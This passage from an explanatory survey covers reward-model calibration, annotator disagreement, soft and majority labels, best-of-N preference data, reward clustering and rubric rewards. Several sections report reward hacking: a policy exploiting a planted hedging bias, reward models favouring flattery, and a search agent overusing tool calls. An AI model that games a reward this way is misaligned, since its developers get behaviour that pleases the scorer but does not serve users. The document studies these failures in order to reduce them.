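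Soft labels can also mislead, because small panels are noisy. If four people choose by tossing coins, the larger side averages 69% of the votes. A lone dissenter may also have made a mistake. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, acknowledges that a 2–1 split could come from one annotator misreading the post. It found that models trained on majority labels were overconfident about contested posts, and it offers the untested hypothesis that reward models have the same fault.

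### Whether reward models notice disagreement

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual votes behind two datasets whose creators had published only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Annotators preferred different responses on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, even excluding pairs where every annotator's preference was slight. The published version of HelpSteer2 also overstated agreement by leaving out pairs with high disagreement.

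Most of the disagreement came from taste or unclear prompts. In the samples the team read, the length and detail of the responses contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Prompts open to more than one reading contributed to about a fifth in both datasets. Errors in the responses, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, contributed to 14% in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

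The team then trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on either majority labels or individual votes, with each vote as a separate example. Training on individual votes has nearly the same effect as training on soft labels. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, the majority-label model gave its favoured response an average chance of 79%, compared with 67% for the model trained on individual votes. On pairs that most annotators called a tie, the figures were 66% and 58%. Measured in log-odds, training on individual votes roughly halved the model's confidence on both kinds of pairs.

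The less confident model was no better at identifying disagreement. Zhang and colleagues tested whether small reward gaps identified pairs on which annotators had strong but opposite preferences. They measured this with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a divisive pair has a smaller gap than a pair people agree on. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

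| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, individual votes | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Separate mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Distribution over five ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

Two large public reward models did no better on MultiPref, with AUROCs of 0.494 for Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model and 0.400 for Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter one. Each test set had 500 pairs, and only 11% to 15% of pairs are this divisive, so the AUROCs are uncertain by about 0.04. Most of the single-score models are therefore indistinguishable from guessing. Training on individual votes lowered the model's confidence in general but did not improve its ability to identify which pairs divide people.

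The last two models in the table show that the text of a prompt and its responses gives some clues about disagreement. The third model estimates a mean and a variance for each response and detects divisive pairs by comparing the difference in means with the spread. It had an advantage over the Bradley-Terry models because it also learned from annotators' ratings of how strong their preferences were.

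### Soft labels against majority labels

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, compared the two kinds of label more widely, using MultiPref, HelpSteer2, its successor HelpSteer3, and PersonalLLM, whose ten "annotators" are themselves reward models. After processing, the training sets had between 8,000 and 40,000 pairs. The team counted a tie as half a vote for each side and discarded pairs whose votes split evenly, so even the soft-label data contained no 50–50 pairs.

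They trained Llama-3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and tested them on RewardBench and on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences. As expected, majority labels produced larger reward gaps than soft labels. Each cell in the table shows the soft-label result first, then the majority-label result.

| Training data and model size | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench log loss | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P log loss |
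|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1B | 44.7% / 58.6% | 0.726 / 1.130 | 55.6% / 56.2% | 0.696 / 0.888 |
| HelpSteer2, 1B | 72.2% / 73.5% | 0.596 / 0.582 | 57.3% / 57.4% | 0.679 / 0.678 |
| HelpSteer3, 1B | 69.1% / 64.8% | 0.814 / 0.895 | 59.0% / 59.0% | 0.883 / 1.002 |
| PersonalLLM, 1B | 71.3% / 68.6% | 0.722 / 1.276 | 57.5% / 58.5% | 0.759 / 1.232 |
| MultiPref, 8B | 72.6% / 69.0% | 0.584 / 0.899 | 60.4% / 59.9% | 0.663 / 0.911 |
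| HelpSteer2, 8B | 87.1% / 85.1% | 0.416 / 0.438 | 60.4% / 60.0% | 0.732 / 0.669 |

Majority labels worsened the log loss in nine of these twelve comparisons and the Brier score in ten. All the exceptions came from HelpSteer2. Accuracy rose in five comparisons and fell in six, although Fang and colleagues describe the accuracy gains from majority labels as moderate. The largest gain, on the first line of the table, was over a model that did worse than guessing. The 3-billion-parameter models were also inconsistent. With MultiPref, majority labels raised accuracy on RewardBench from 71.7% to 75.9%, but on PPE-P they lowered it from 59.3% to 57.1% and worsened the Brier score from 0.236 to 0.295.

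Soft labels did not guarantee good forecasts either. On PPE-P, only two of the six soft-label models in the table had a lower log loss than a constant forecast of 50%, which has a log loss of 0.693. One reason may be that the benchmark's prompts and judges differ from those in the training data. The published scores are for raw forecasts, so they don't show how much a single scaling factor would correct the error caused by majority labels.

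### Similar quality or divided opinion

Fang and colleagues also object to soft labels in a Bradley-Terry model, because the model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap between the two responses' scores. A gap of 0.41 might mean that nearly everyone finds the responses about equally good and 60% slightly prefer the first, or that 60% strongly prefer the first and 40% strongly prefer the second. In both cases, 60% is a correct forecast of how many people will choose the first response. The objection matters when a developer trains a policy on the scores, since they may want to steer it away from responses that many people dislike.

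Their alternative is a Gaussian reward model, which treats a response's value as a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s. The probability that people prefer response 1 to response 2 is

Φ( (r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both standard deviations are 1, a difference of 0.36 between the means gives 60%. If both are 5, it takes a difference of 1.8 to give the same forecast. The difference in means can therefore be large even when the forecast is close to 50%.

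Preference data alone cannot determine these numbers, because multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same factor leaves all the forecasts unchanged. Fang and colleagues therefore add two quality thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, which sort responses into bad, normal and good. Suppose a response exceeds the lower threshold with probability q₁ and the higher one with probability q₂. If z₁ and z₂ are the corresponding points on the standard normal curve, then

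s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁

For example, if the thresholds are −1 and 1, a response that exceeds them with probabilities of 84% and 16% has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A response that exceeds them with probabilities of 69% and 31% also has a mean of 0, but a standard deviation of 2.

The team trained the Gaussian model on soft preference labels and threshold labels together. Trained on MultiPref, the best 8-billion-parameter version scored 82.9% on RewardBench with a log loss of 0.459, compared with 72.6% and 0.584 for Bradley-Terry trained on soft labels. With HelpSteer2, the same version raised accuracy only from 87.1% to 88.0% and lowered log loss from 0.416 to 0.408. Without threshold labels, the Gaussian model performed about as well as Bradley-Terry overall, and its means and standard deviations were strongly correlated.

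These gains may also come from the threshold labels. No human threshold labels existed, so the team generated labels with a stronger reward model or with language models acting as judges. The reward model that supplied the labels for the best version scores 93.1% on RewardBench by itself. None of the Bradley-Terry baselines had this extra information, so the comparison doesn't show how much the variance contributed. Each response also received only one grade from one source, so part of the estimated variance may reflect how hard that grade is to predict rather than how much people disagree. A simulation supports the method more clearly, because the method recovered the true means and variances when the threshold labels came from the true distributions.

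Fang and colleagues also used reward models trained on MultiPref to guide a 1-billion-parameter policy, with a stronger reward model in place of human judgment. When they picked the best of several responses, soft labels, majority labels and the plain Gaussian model worked about equally well. In reinforcement learning with PPO, a standard algorithm, the policies trained with the majority-label and plain Gaussian models soon deteriorated, while the one trained with the thresholded Gaussian model stayed stable. This is consistent with the fact that PPO, unlike picking the best response, is affected by the size of the gaps between scores. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from each score further improved the choice of best response.

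A normal distribution has only one peak, so it is a rather poor fit for the ratings of a response that half of people love and half hate. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* instead trains a reward model to assign a probability to each rating on a scale, which allows two peaks.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) represents disagreement among people with an ensemble of reward models. Each model casts a weighted vote for the response it scores higher. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, each response's share of the vote equals the share of people who prefer it. If 60% of people prefer the first response, models with 60% of the weight should score it higher. Differences between the models represent the disagreement, so no individual model has to narrow the gap between its scores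 for the two responses.

The ensemble can be small. If a developer could copy the preferences of k randomly chosen people, the expected squared error for any pair would be at most 1/(4k), or 0.01 with 25 people. But nobody observes a person's complete preferences, so Halpern and colleagues train the models one after another on soft labels, fitting each model to the difference between the annotators' shares and the ensemble's current forecasts.

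On four datasets, ensembles of two to four models had a lower squared error than any single model that always picks one side. That is a weak baseline, because its squared error on a 60–40 pair is at least 0.16, whereas a Bradley-Terry model trained on soft labels could forecast 60%. The authors count only the order of the scores because they expect it to largely determine what a policy learns. Their results show that several rankings represent a divided population better than one, but not that an ensemble forecasts better than a calibrated reward gap.

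### Runaway gaps on hard labels

A model flexible enough to memorise individual votes also keeps widening its gaps, but more and more slowly. With one hard label, the slope of the loss with respect to the gap Δ has magnitude 1/(1 + exp(Δ)). If each step changes the gap in proportion to the slope, reaching a gap of 10 takes about 145 times as long as reaching a gap of 5. Stopping after one pass through the data therefore limits the widening but doesn't remove its cause.

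*Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) illustrates the danger with three options whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0, in data that compare some options far more often than others. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an option with reward 0 beats the best one 27% of the time. If it wins their only comparison, nothing in the data limits its estimated reward, and a policy trained on that estimate will choose it. The paper proposes softening the labels by gradually replacing them with the model's own predictions during training.

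Another remedy is label smoothing, which lowers every hard label from 1 to, say, 0.9. *GRAM* (2025) derives a version of it as a penalty added to the Bradley-Terry loss, and reports that it raised accuracy from 68.4% to 70.6% in one test and from 82.1% to 83.6% in another. Smoothing treats a unanimous pair and a 3–2 pair alike, but it needs no extra votes. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* notes that earlier studies of soft labels had not compared them with a range of smoothing levels, which left the case for collecting extra votes incomplete. Fang and colleagues also omit smoothing from their baselines.

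Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, cap the gap with a Bayesian penalty. Their model outputs a Beta distribution over the probability z that people prefer the chosen response. The loss is

−E[ln z] + λ · KL

where KL measures how far this distribution has moved from the uniform one, in which every value of z is equally likely. The first term alone pushes the average forecast towards 100%. With the penalty, the loss is lowest at a forecast of

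(1 + 1/λ) / (2 + 1/λ)

which is 92% when λ is 0.1 and 67% when λ is 1. The effect is like starting with one imaginary vote on each side and counting the real label as 1/λ votes. If the data contain many votes and 60% favour one response, the same calculation with λ = 0.1 gives a forecast of 58%, slightly too cautious.

The reward model also receives a set of example preferences before it scores a new pair. In the full method, the penalty weakens as the number of examples grows. With eight examples and a base value of 0.1, the cap rises to 98.8%. Hong and colleagues tested the method by reversing a fraction of the examples and checking whether the model followed the reversed preference on the same fraction of new pairs. With 32 examples, the average error was 0.26 for a Bradley-Terry version, 0.25 for the Beta version without the penalty and 0.10 for the full method, so the penalty accounts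 for nearly all of the improvement. Hong and colleagues call this error ECE, but it measures how often the model chooses each side rather than whether its forecast probabilities are correct.

### Choosing the best of N responses

Developers often build preference pairs by generating N responses to a prompt, selecting the best one, and pairing it with another response as the loser. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) works out what a Bradley-Terry model learns from such pairs. The paper assumes that a hidden true reward ranks all responses and that the judge always picks the best, so its theory includes no disagreement.

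The calculation is simplest when the losing response is a separate random draw. Let F(y) be the share of generated responses that score no higher than y. The best of N scores no higher than y with probability F(y)ᴺ, because all N responses must do so. If each individual response is rare, y is therefore about N · F(y)ᴺ⁻¹ times as common among the winners as among the losers. The reward that minimises the loss is the logarithm of this ratio, so the gap between two responses is

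(N − 1) · ln( F(y) / F(y′) )

The gap between a response at the 90th percentile and one at the 50th is 0.59 with N = 2, a forecast of 64%. It grows to 1.76 (85%) with N = 4 and to 8.8 (99.99%) with N = 16. In this simple case, raising N from 2 to 16 multiplies every gap by 15, which is pure scale inflation.

The forecasts are calibrated only for data collected the way the developer collected it. They give the probability that the first response is the winner, given that these two responses appear as a pair. The gap also depends on which responses the generator produces. It grows if more of them fall between the two in quality, even though people's preference between the two hasn't changed.

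Developers usually take the losing response from the same N responses as the winner, either at random or by choosing the worst. The better response then wins whenever the two are paired. Pukdee and colleagues show that the loss keeps falling as the gap between the responses' rewards grows, so only the limits of the model or its training keep the gap finite.

The authors still consider wide gaps an advantage because they want to rank responses correctly. A reward estimated from limited data contains errors, but an error reverses the ranking of two responses only if it is larger than the gap between them. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), by the same three authors, had already shown that wider gaps in the target reward make it easier to learn. The advantage here is that a reward model needs fewer labels, whereas Razin and colleagues argue for high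 reward variance because it helps a policy learn faster.

A large N also makes the model's estimates less reliable for middling responses, because the winners all come from the top of the range and the data contain few comparisons between middling responses. In a simulation, large N gave higher accuracy when there were few pairs. From 8,192 pairs upwards, N = 2 was at least as accurate as larger values, and with 131,072 pairs it beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points.

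The team also tested the trade-off on real prompts, with a strong reward model as the judge. Training on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs with N = 2. The larger N needed a quarter as many labels but twice as many generated responses. Small N caught up as the data grew but never overtook large N.

Picking the best of 16 responses does save labels, because each choice gives the developer 15 comparisons. But all of these tests measure accuracy, which would not change if the developer divided every score gap by N − 1 after training. Wide gaps help while the model is learning the ranking, and a developer who needs to forecast human preferences can then recalibrate the scores on individual votes.

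## Equally good answers given different scores

The question "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019" has several correct answers because the tournament has both singles and doubles titles. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored eight answers with Skywork V1, a popular Bradley-Terry reward model. Novak Djokovic, the men's singles champion, scored −1.3. Barbora Strýcová and Hsieh Su-wei, who won the women's doubles together, scored −1.7 and −8.2. The men's doubles champions, Juan Sebastián Cabal and Robert Farah, scored −15.4 and −19.3. Two wrong answers, Jack Sock and Martina Hingis, scored −18.8 and −21.9, so Sock ranked above Farah.

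These gaps imply absurd forecasts of which answer people will prefer. The gap of 18 between Djokovic and Farah means odds of about 66 million to one in favor of Djokovic, and the gap of 6.5 between the women's doubles partners means odds of 665 to one. Some people may well prefer the more famous name, but not in proportions close to these.

Viswanathan and colleagues call a reward model oversensitive if it gives different scores to equally good responses. This is close to making arbitrary distinctions, but they define "equally good" by usefulness rather than by people's preferences. They attribute any preference between equally useful responses to personal context, differing interpretations or bias.

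### Discriminative ability and specificity

The paper measures a reward model by two probabilities. Let u be the true quality of a response, r its score and ε a tolerance, so that a gap of ε or less counts as a tie:

discriminative ability = P( r(a) > r(b) + ε, given u(a) > u(b) )

specificity = P( |r(a) − r(b)| ≤ ε, given u(a) = u(b) )

The Wimbledon example has six correct and two wrong answers, which makes 12 unequal pairs and 16 equal ones. With a tolerance of 3, Skywork V1 ranks 10 of the 12 unequal pairs correctly (83.3%) but ties only 4 of the 16 equal ones (25%). ArmoRM's scores here range only from 0.031 to 0.084. With a tolerance of 0.008, it ranks 7 of the unequal pairs correctly and ties 3 of the equal ones.

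A wider tolerance can only raise specificity and lower discriminative ability. With no tolerance, a continuous score has a specificity of about zero, because two different texts almost never get the same number. This doesn't show up in most benchmarks, because they contain only pairs in which one response is better.

### How a perfect ranking can separate equals

The proof assumes that quality comes in whole-number levels, and that

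r = s·u + d + η

where s is the reward for one extra level, d is a constant and η is everything else that affects the score. If η always lies between −s/2 and s/2, two responses of different quality start at least s apart, and the errors can never quite close that distance. The better response therefore always scores higher. Two responses of equal quality differ only by their errors, which are almost never the same.

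If the errors are spread evenly over their range, and the tolerance ε is measured in units of s, specificity is ε(2 − ε) and discriminative ability between neighbouring levels is 1 − ε²/2. With no tolerance, specificity is 0% and discriminative ability is 100%. With a tolerance of half a level, they are 75% and 87.5%. Their average peaks at 83.3%, when the tolerance is two thirds of a level.

Rounding the scores does better, provided the threshold is in the right place. If there are only two levels of quality, good and bad, a threshold halfway between them gives every good response a 1 and every bad one a 0, so both measures reach 100%. But if the threshold falls in the middle of the good responses' scores, half of all pairs of good responses get different scores, a full point apart.

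If errors are normally distributed, no threshold separates the two levels perfectly. Suppose the levels are two standard deviations of error apart. Raw scores rank 92% of unequal pairs correctly and reverse the other 8%. With a threshold halfway between the levels, 71% of unequal pairs are still ranked correctly, 27% become ties and 2.5% are reversed, while 73% of equal pairs tie. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that this threshold always improves the average of the two measures for any tolerance below one level, though sometimes by only about a percentage point.

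They argue that reward variance, which Razin and colleagues had shown a policy needs in order to learn quickly, helps only if it comes from differences in quality. In the even-spread model with equal numbers of good and bad responses, a quarter of the variance comes from differences between responses of equal quality. On an easy prompt that the policy always answers well, all of the variance does, and GRPO's normalisation then scales those differences up to the same size as on any other prompt. The errors do not average out over training, because the same text always gets the same score. A policy can therefore learn what the reward model happens to favour.

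The experiments of Razin and colleagues could not settle this point, because they used ArmoRM in place of human judges and treated all the distinctions it made between answers as real differences in quality, including any that were arbitrary.

### Reward clustering

In practice nobody knows where the levels lie, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them for each group of responses to a prompt. They first score every response four times, each time switching off a random 2% of the reward model's units, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. They then calculate the standard deviation σ of each response's four scores.

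For each pair of responses, they then estimate the chance that the two scores are equivalent, meaning less than Δ apart. If g is the gap between the scores and S = √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²), that chance is

Φ( (Δ − g) / S ) − Φ( (−Δ − g) / S )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A clustering algorithm merges responses into groups as long as every pair within a group has a chance above a limit p\*. Finally, the groups are ranked by their mean score, and each response receives its group's rank, a whole number, as its reward.

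Δ and p\* differ between reward models. The team chose them using just 13 handwritten prompts, and settled on Δ = 10 and p\* = 0.8 for Skywork V1. If σ is 2 for every response, scores up to 7.6 apart count as equivalent under those settings. This splits the seven Wimbledon scores given above into two groups. Djokovic, Strýcová and Hsieh share the higher reward, while Cabal and Farah share the lower one with Sock and Hingis.

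Clustering thus removes the score differences among three champions and stops Sock from outranking Farah, but it can't raise the men's doubles champions above the wrong answers. The proof doesn't cover this case because it requires errors smaller than half a level, and here the correct answers alone are spread over 18 points and overlap with the wrong ones.

Dropout measures how much a score varies when parts of the network are missing. This doesn't show whether two answers are equally good, because a reward model can be consistently wrong. The number of dropout passes, from 3 to 12, also made no difference to the results, which suggests that they depend mostly on the width Δ.

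Grouping scores can also treat equal gaps differently, depending on whether they cross a boundary between groups. Scores of 0, 4, 8 and 12 could become 0, 0, 1 and 1, which removes the gap between the first two but turns the equal gap between the second and third into a full point. Neighbouring groups also end up one point apart whether their original scores differed by 8 or by 80.

### Results on the Ties subset

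*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) had already introduced a test for this fault. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas. One area, Ties, has 102 handmade prompts with many correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Accuracy on a Ties prompt requires every correct answer to outscore every wrong one. A second measure, the margin, requires the gap between the lowest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one to exceed the spread among the correct answers' scores. Malik and colleagues want the reward model to push a policy towards correct answers more strongly than towards one particular correct answer, since favoring one would make the policy less varied.

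Accuracy makes up 60% of the Ties score and the margin 40%, so the margin accounts for only about a fifteenth of the overall benchmark score. Some researchers drop the Ties subset. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) excludes it because it doesn't fit the paper's evaluation setting. *IdeaReward* (2026), which trains reward models to judge research ideas, treats ties as a defect. It reports that language models that rate ideas in whole numbers often tie on more than 40–60% of pairs, while its own models produce exact ties on at most 1.14%. A low tie rate is weak evidence that a model judges well, because even random continuous scores rarely tie.

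Viswanathan and colleagues used the Ties prompts to measure discriminative ability and specificity pair by pair, treating all correct answers as equal and all wrong answers as equal. They put each prompt's scores on a common scale and counted gaps of up to 10% of the spread as ties. Each cell shows the raw result first, then the result after clustering.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Standard accuracy | Standard margin |
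|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% / 97.4% | 42.4% / 52.5% | 99.0% / 74.5% | 52.0% / 62.8% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% / 96.0% | 45.2% / 50.4% | 88.2% / 67.7% | 46.1% / 40.2% |
| GRM | 97.0% / 82.6% | 41.4% / 78.5% | 83.3% / 35.3% | 44.1% / 59.8% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% / 85.4% | 35.4% / 56.0% | 68.6% / 36.3% | 20.6% / 54.9% |

All four raw models rank answers nearly perfectly but have poor specificity, as the proof describes. Clustering raises specificity about two and a half times as much as it lowers discriminative ability, and more than five times as much for Skywork V1. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse it is to miss a real difference than to report a false one, and the paper weights the two errors equally.

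Standard accuracy falls much further because a whole prompt counts as wrong if even one correct answer is in the same group as a wrong one, even if every other pair is right. The combined Ties score fell for all four models, from 80.2% to 69.8% for Skywork V1 and from 67.7% to 45.1% for GRM.

Simpler remedies did not help much. Averaging four dropout scores did not change Skywork V1's results, so the grouping matters, not the repeated scoring. Splitting each prompt's scores at the median raised specificity to about 60% but cut discriminative ability to about 67%, because a prompt rarely has equal numbers of correct and wrong answers.

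The size of the gain for Skywork V1 is somewhat uncertain, because in the paper's separate test of dropout passes, the default setting has a discriminative ability of 98.2% and a specificity of 43.6%, almost the same as with the raw scores.

### A planted preference for hedging

Viswanathan and colleagues tested whether a policy would exploit such distinctions by planting one in the reward models' training data. They sorted a language model's responses by whether they followed precise instructions and whether they used hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". In most training pairs, one response followed the instructions and the other did not, and the two were alike in tone. In the remaining 10% or 20%, the two were equally correct and the label favoured the one that hedged. The team trained Bradley-Terry reward models on these mixtures, then trained policies on the reward models.

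When 20% of pairs were about hedging, policies trained on the raw scores improved at following instructions and then got worse, while their use of hedging words climbed. One prompt was a riddle about a place that is easy to enter but hard to leave. By step 112, the policy trained on raw scores answered that it "could be a Casino possibly" and added "possibly due to" to one clause after another. The policy trained on clustered rewards settled on a plain answer, a casino, by step 64 and kept it. Clustering allowed some hedging but preserved performance on the main task.

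When 10% of pairs were about hedging, using raw scores still did some damage, but less. Clipping the most extreme scores worked well at 10% but very badly at 20%.

Real reward models have similar biases. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured five high-quality reward models and found biases involving length, flattery, overconfidence, the order of answers and the style of particular language models.

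The experiment favours clustering in one respect. No pair compares a correct but confident response with an incorrect but hedged one, so the labels don't determine how much hedging is worth relative to correctness. The labels on each question are unanimous, so nothing in the data limits the reward gap for hedging or the one for correctness, and their relative size depends on how quickly the reward model learns each. Clustering works if hedging ends up with the smaller gap, as intended, but it would not remove a bias whose gap was larger than that for correctness.

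### Training on real reward models

The main experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on 60,000 prompts. Half were mathematics problems and precise instructions, and half were ordinary user requests. The experiment ran each combination of the four reward models above and two strengths of drift penalty three times. Testing on three benchmarks gave 24 comparisons between raw and clustered rewards. Clustering was better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of them and, by the paper's criterion, significantly worse in none.

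That criterion is loose, because it counts a difference whenever the ranges of one standard deviation around the two averages do not overlap. With three runs on each side, about one to three of the 24 comparisons would favour clustering by chance alone. Ten did, which is clearly more, although the comparisons are not independent because all three tests used the same policies.

With the stronger drift penalty (β = 0.05), the results on MATH, a set of competition problems, show how much the criterion can miss. The policy scored 47.2 before any of this training.

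| Reward model | Raw rewards | Clustered rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 51.9 ± 0.3 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Skywork V2 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 33.4 ± 28.3 |
| GRM | 48.5 ± 0.3 | 49.0 ± 0.5 |
| ArmoRM | 20.8 ± 16.8 | 45.1 ± 1.5 |

The 0.7-point gain for Skywork V1 counts as an improvement, but the 18-point loss for Skywork V2 does not count as a regression because its error bar is so wide. In one of the three Skywork V2 runs, the policy started answering the worked examples in its prompt instead of the question. The figures are consistent with two runs scoring near 50 and one near zero. Viswanathan and colleagues note that policies trained on raw rewards fail in the same way, so clustering may not be the cause, but three runs are too few to show how often this happens with either kind of reward.

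Clustering's largest gains mostly recovered losses caused by training on raw scores. Training on ArmoRM's raw scores sharply lowered the policy's mathematics score, and clustering brought it back to 45.1, still below the 47.2 it had before training. With the weaker penalty, clustering raised GRM's result from 39.5 to 45.9, also below the starting score. Clustering added little with Skywork V1, whose raw scores already worked.

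The evidence therefore supports clustering more as protection against a poor reward model than as a way to improve results with a good one. It also comes from only one base model and one algorithm. An algorithm without GRPO's normalisation might gain less from clustering.

### The case for fine gradations

The theory assumes a limited number of quality levels. Viswanathan and colleagues defend this by arguing that people can perceive only so many differences. But people's perceptions don't sort responses into levels. Someone may see no difference between A and B, or between B and C, and still prefer A to C, which no set of levels can represent.

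Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that the distinctions between excellent and merely great responses matter most. Under the InstructGPT objective, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β). If true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, 63% of the trained policy's responses come from the top tenth by quality, so errors there do the most harm. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a reward model that ranks only the top tenth correctly gets close to the best achievable result at moderate drift from the original policy.

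But their calculations concern responses ranked in the wrong order, and a tie lowers quality less than a reversal does. In the same example, correct continuous scores give an average quality of 0.900, and rounding them to ten equal levels gives 0.892. With two levels, split at the middle, the average cannot exceed 0.75. So the argument is a reason to avoid very coarse rewards, but hardly a reason to avoid moderate rounding.

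Other studies show the drawbacks of coarse rewards. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) found that a pass/fail reward gave credit to only 21 of 6,000 responses and none to a response that had earned 92% of the available marks. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), all eight responses failed in 18% of groups, so the policy learned nothing from those groups. Clustering is less prone to this problem because it looks for differences within each group, but it has the same effect whenever good and bad responses land in one cluster. Viswanathan and colleagues concede that clustering may slow learning and so lower a model's peak ability.

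The most direct counterexample is *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), which deliberately gives different scores to answers that an automatic checker treats as equal. Its method for mathematics first uses the checker to sort answers into right and wrong, then spreads the reward model's scores within each set. On problems whose answers are hard to check, a 4-billion-parameter policy scored 66.3 with this method, 57.1 with the checker alone and 54.6 with the reward model alone.

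But the checker often gave the same score to answers that differed in quality. In a test on hard-to-check problems, the version used for the 57.1 result marked only 38.6% of correct answers as correct, so many of the answers it marked wrong were right. The reward model's finer-grained scores could separate some of these right answers from the wrong ones, which is consistent with the claim that variance between answers of different quality is useful. The same method would also give different scores to answers that really were equal in quality.

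*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, recommends continuous rewards, provided they measure the goal itself. As a cautionary example, it describes a search agent rewarded for the word overlap between its answer and the correct one. The continuous reward kept the agent learning, but it learned to make far too many tool calls, and training collapsed.

Clustering also discards the fixed standard that even a crude checker provides. The whole-number scores it assigns only rank the responses to one prompt, so the best group earns a positive advantage even if every response in it is wrong. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as a general weakness of GRPO with graded rewards, and corrects it by never letting the baseline, the score a response has to beat, fall below the minimum for a correct answer. Cluster ranks have no such minimum, because a response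 ranked 1 can be correct on one prompt and wrong on another.

### What specificity and calibration each miss

Measuring calibration means grouping pairs by the reward model's forecast and checking how people chose, while measuring specificity means grouping pairs by their true quality and checking how the model scored them. The three models from the worked example show how the results can differ, with the near-ties as the equal pairs and the clear pairs as the unequal ones.

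| Model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Reliability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: true probabilities | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| B: all gaps tripled | 100% | 100% | 0.017 |
| C: near-ties scored apart at random | 100% | 0% | 0.0225 |
| C after recalibration | 100% | 0% | 0 |

Specificity doesn't detect scale inflation. Viswanathan and colleagues put each prompt's scores on a common scale before measuring it, so tripling every gap doesn't affect the result, and model B looks as good as model A. A calibration test would detect the inflation, but the recalibrated model C passes that test while still separating every near-tie.

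A deeper difference is that calibration is measured against people's choices, while specificity depends on someone's judgement of which responses are equally good. With the planted preference, the labels favoured the hedged response in every pair that differed only in hedging, so a reward model that gave the hedged response a nearly 100% chance of being preferred would have been perfectly calibrated to them. It would fail on specificity only because the experimenters had decided that hedging makes no difference to quality. Such judgements are easy for colours of the rainbow but much harder for two essays, particularly when annotators disagree.

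Low specificity can come from missing information as well as arbitrariness. Suppose a reward model has no record of who won the men's doubles in 2019. It may reasonably forecast that people will prefer Djokovic to Farah, because most names it doesn't recognise as champions are wrong answers. If such forecasts come true as often as stated, the model is calibrated, even though it has given two correct answers different scores. Clustering can hide this gap, but the model will still lack the missing fact.

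Results from Malik and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. They trained reward models on the same preference data, starting from language models of different sizes. The Ties score rose from 60.6 with an 8-billion-parameter Tulu model to 83.1 with a 70-billion-parameter one, and from 76.4 to 88.3 with the corresponding Llama models. Part of that score is ordinary accuracy, so the figures don't isolate specificity, but larger models also encode more of the answers.

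## Rubrics rewarded for separating answers

Many developers now score responses with a rubric, a written list of criteria for a good answer. A judge, usually a general-purpose language model, checks the response against each criterion, and the reward is the total points for the criteria the response meets. These totals tie far more often than the scores of a Bradley-Terry model, so several teams have looked for rubrics that spread the scores further apart.

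Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward for response y to prompt x as

r(x, y) = Σ wₖ · s(cₖ, x, y)

where wₖ is the weight of criterion cₖ and s is the judge's score on it, often just 1 or 0. Weights can be negative. In an example from *GenRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), an essay on the Taj Mahal earns 8 points for explaining at least three architectural features and loses 8 for factual errors about the monument.

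A rubric makes it easier to see why a response got its score. But the formula doesn't convert a gap between two totals, such as 10 points, into a probability that people will prefer one response over the other.

### Why developers want criteria that discriminate

If all the responses to a prompt get the same total, the policy learns nothing from them. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, found that every response in a group got the same verdict on 52% to 81% of criteria, depending on the dataset and policy. In groups of eight responses, 5.8% of pairs had tied point totals on medical prompts and 20.6% did on science prompts.

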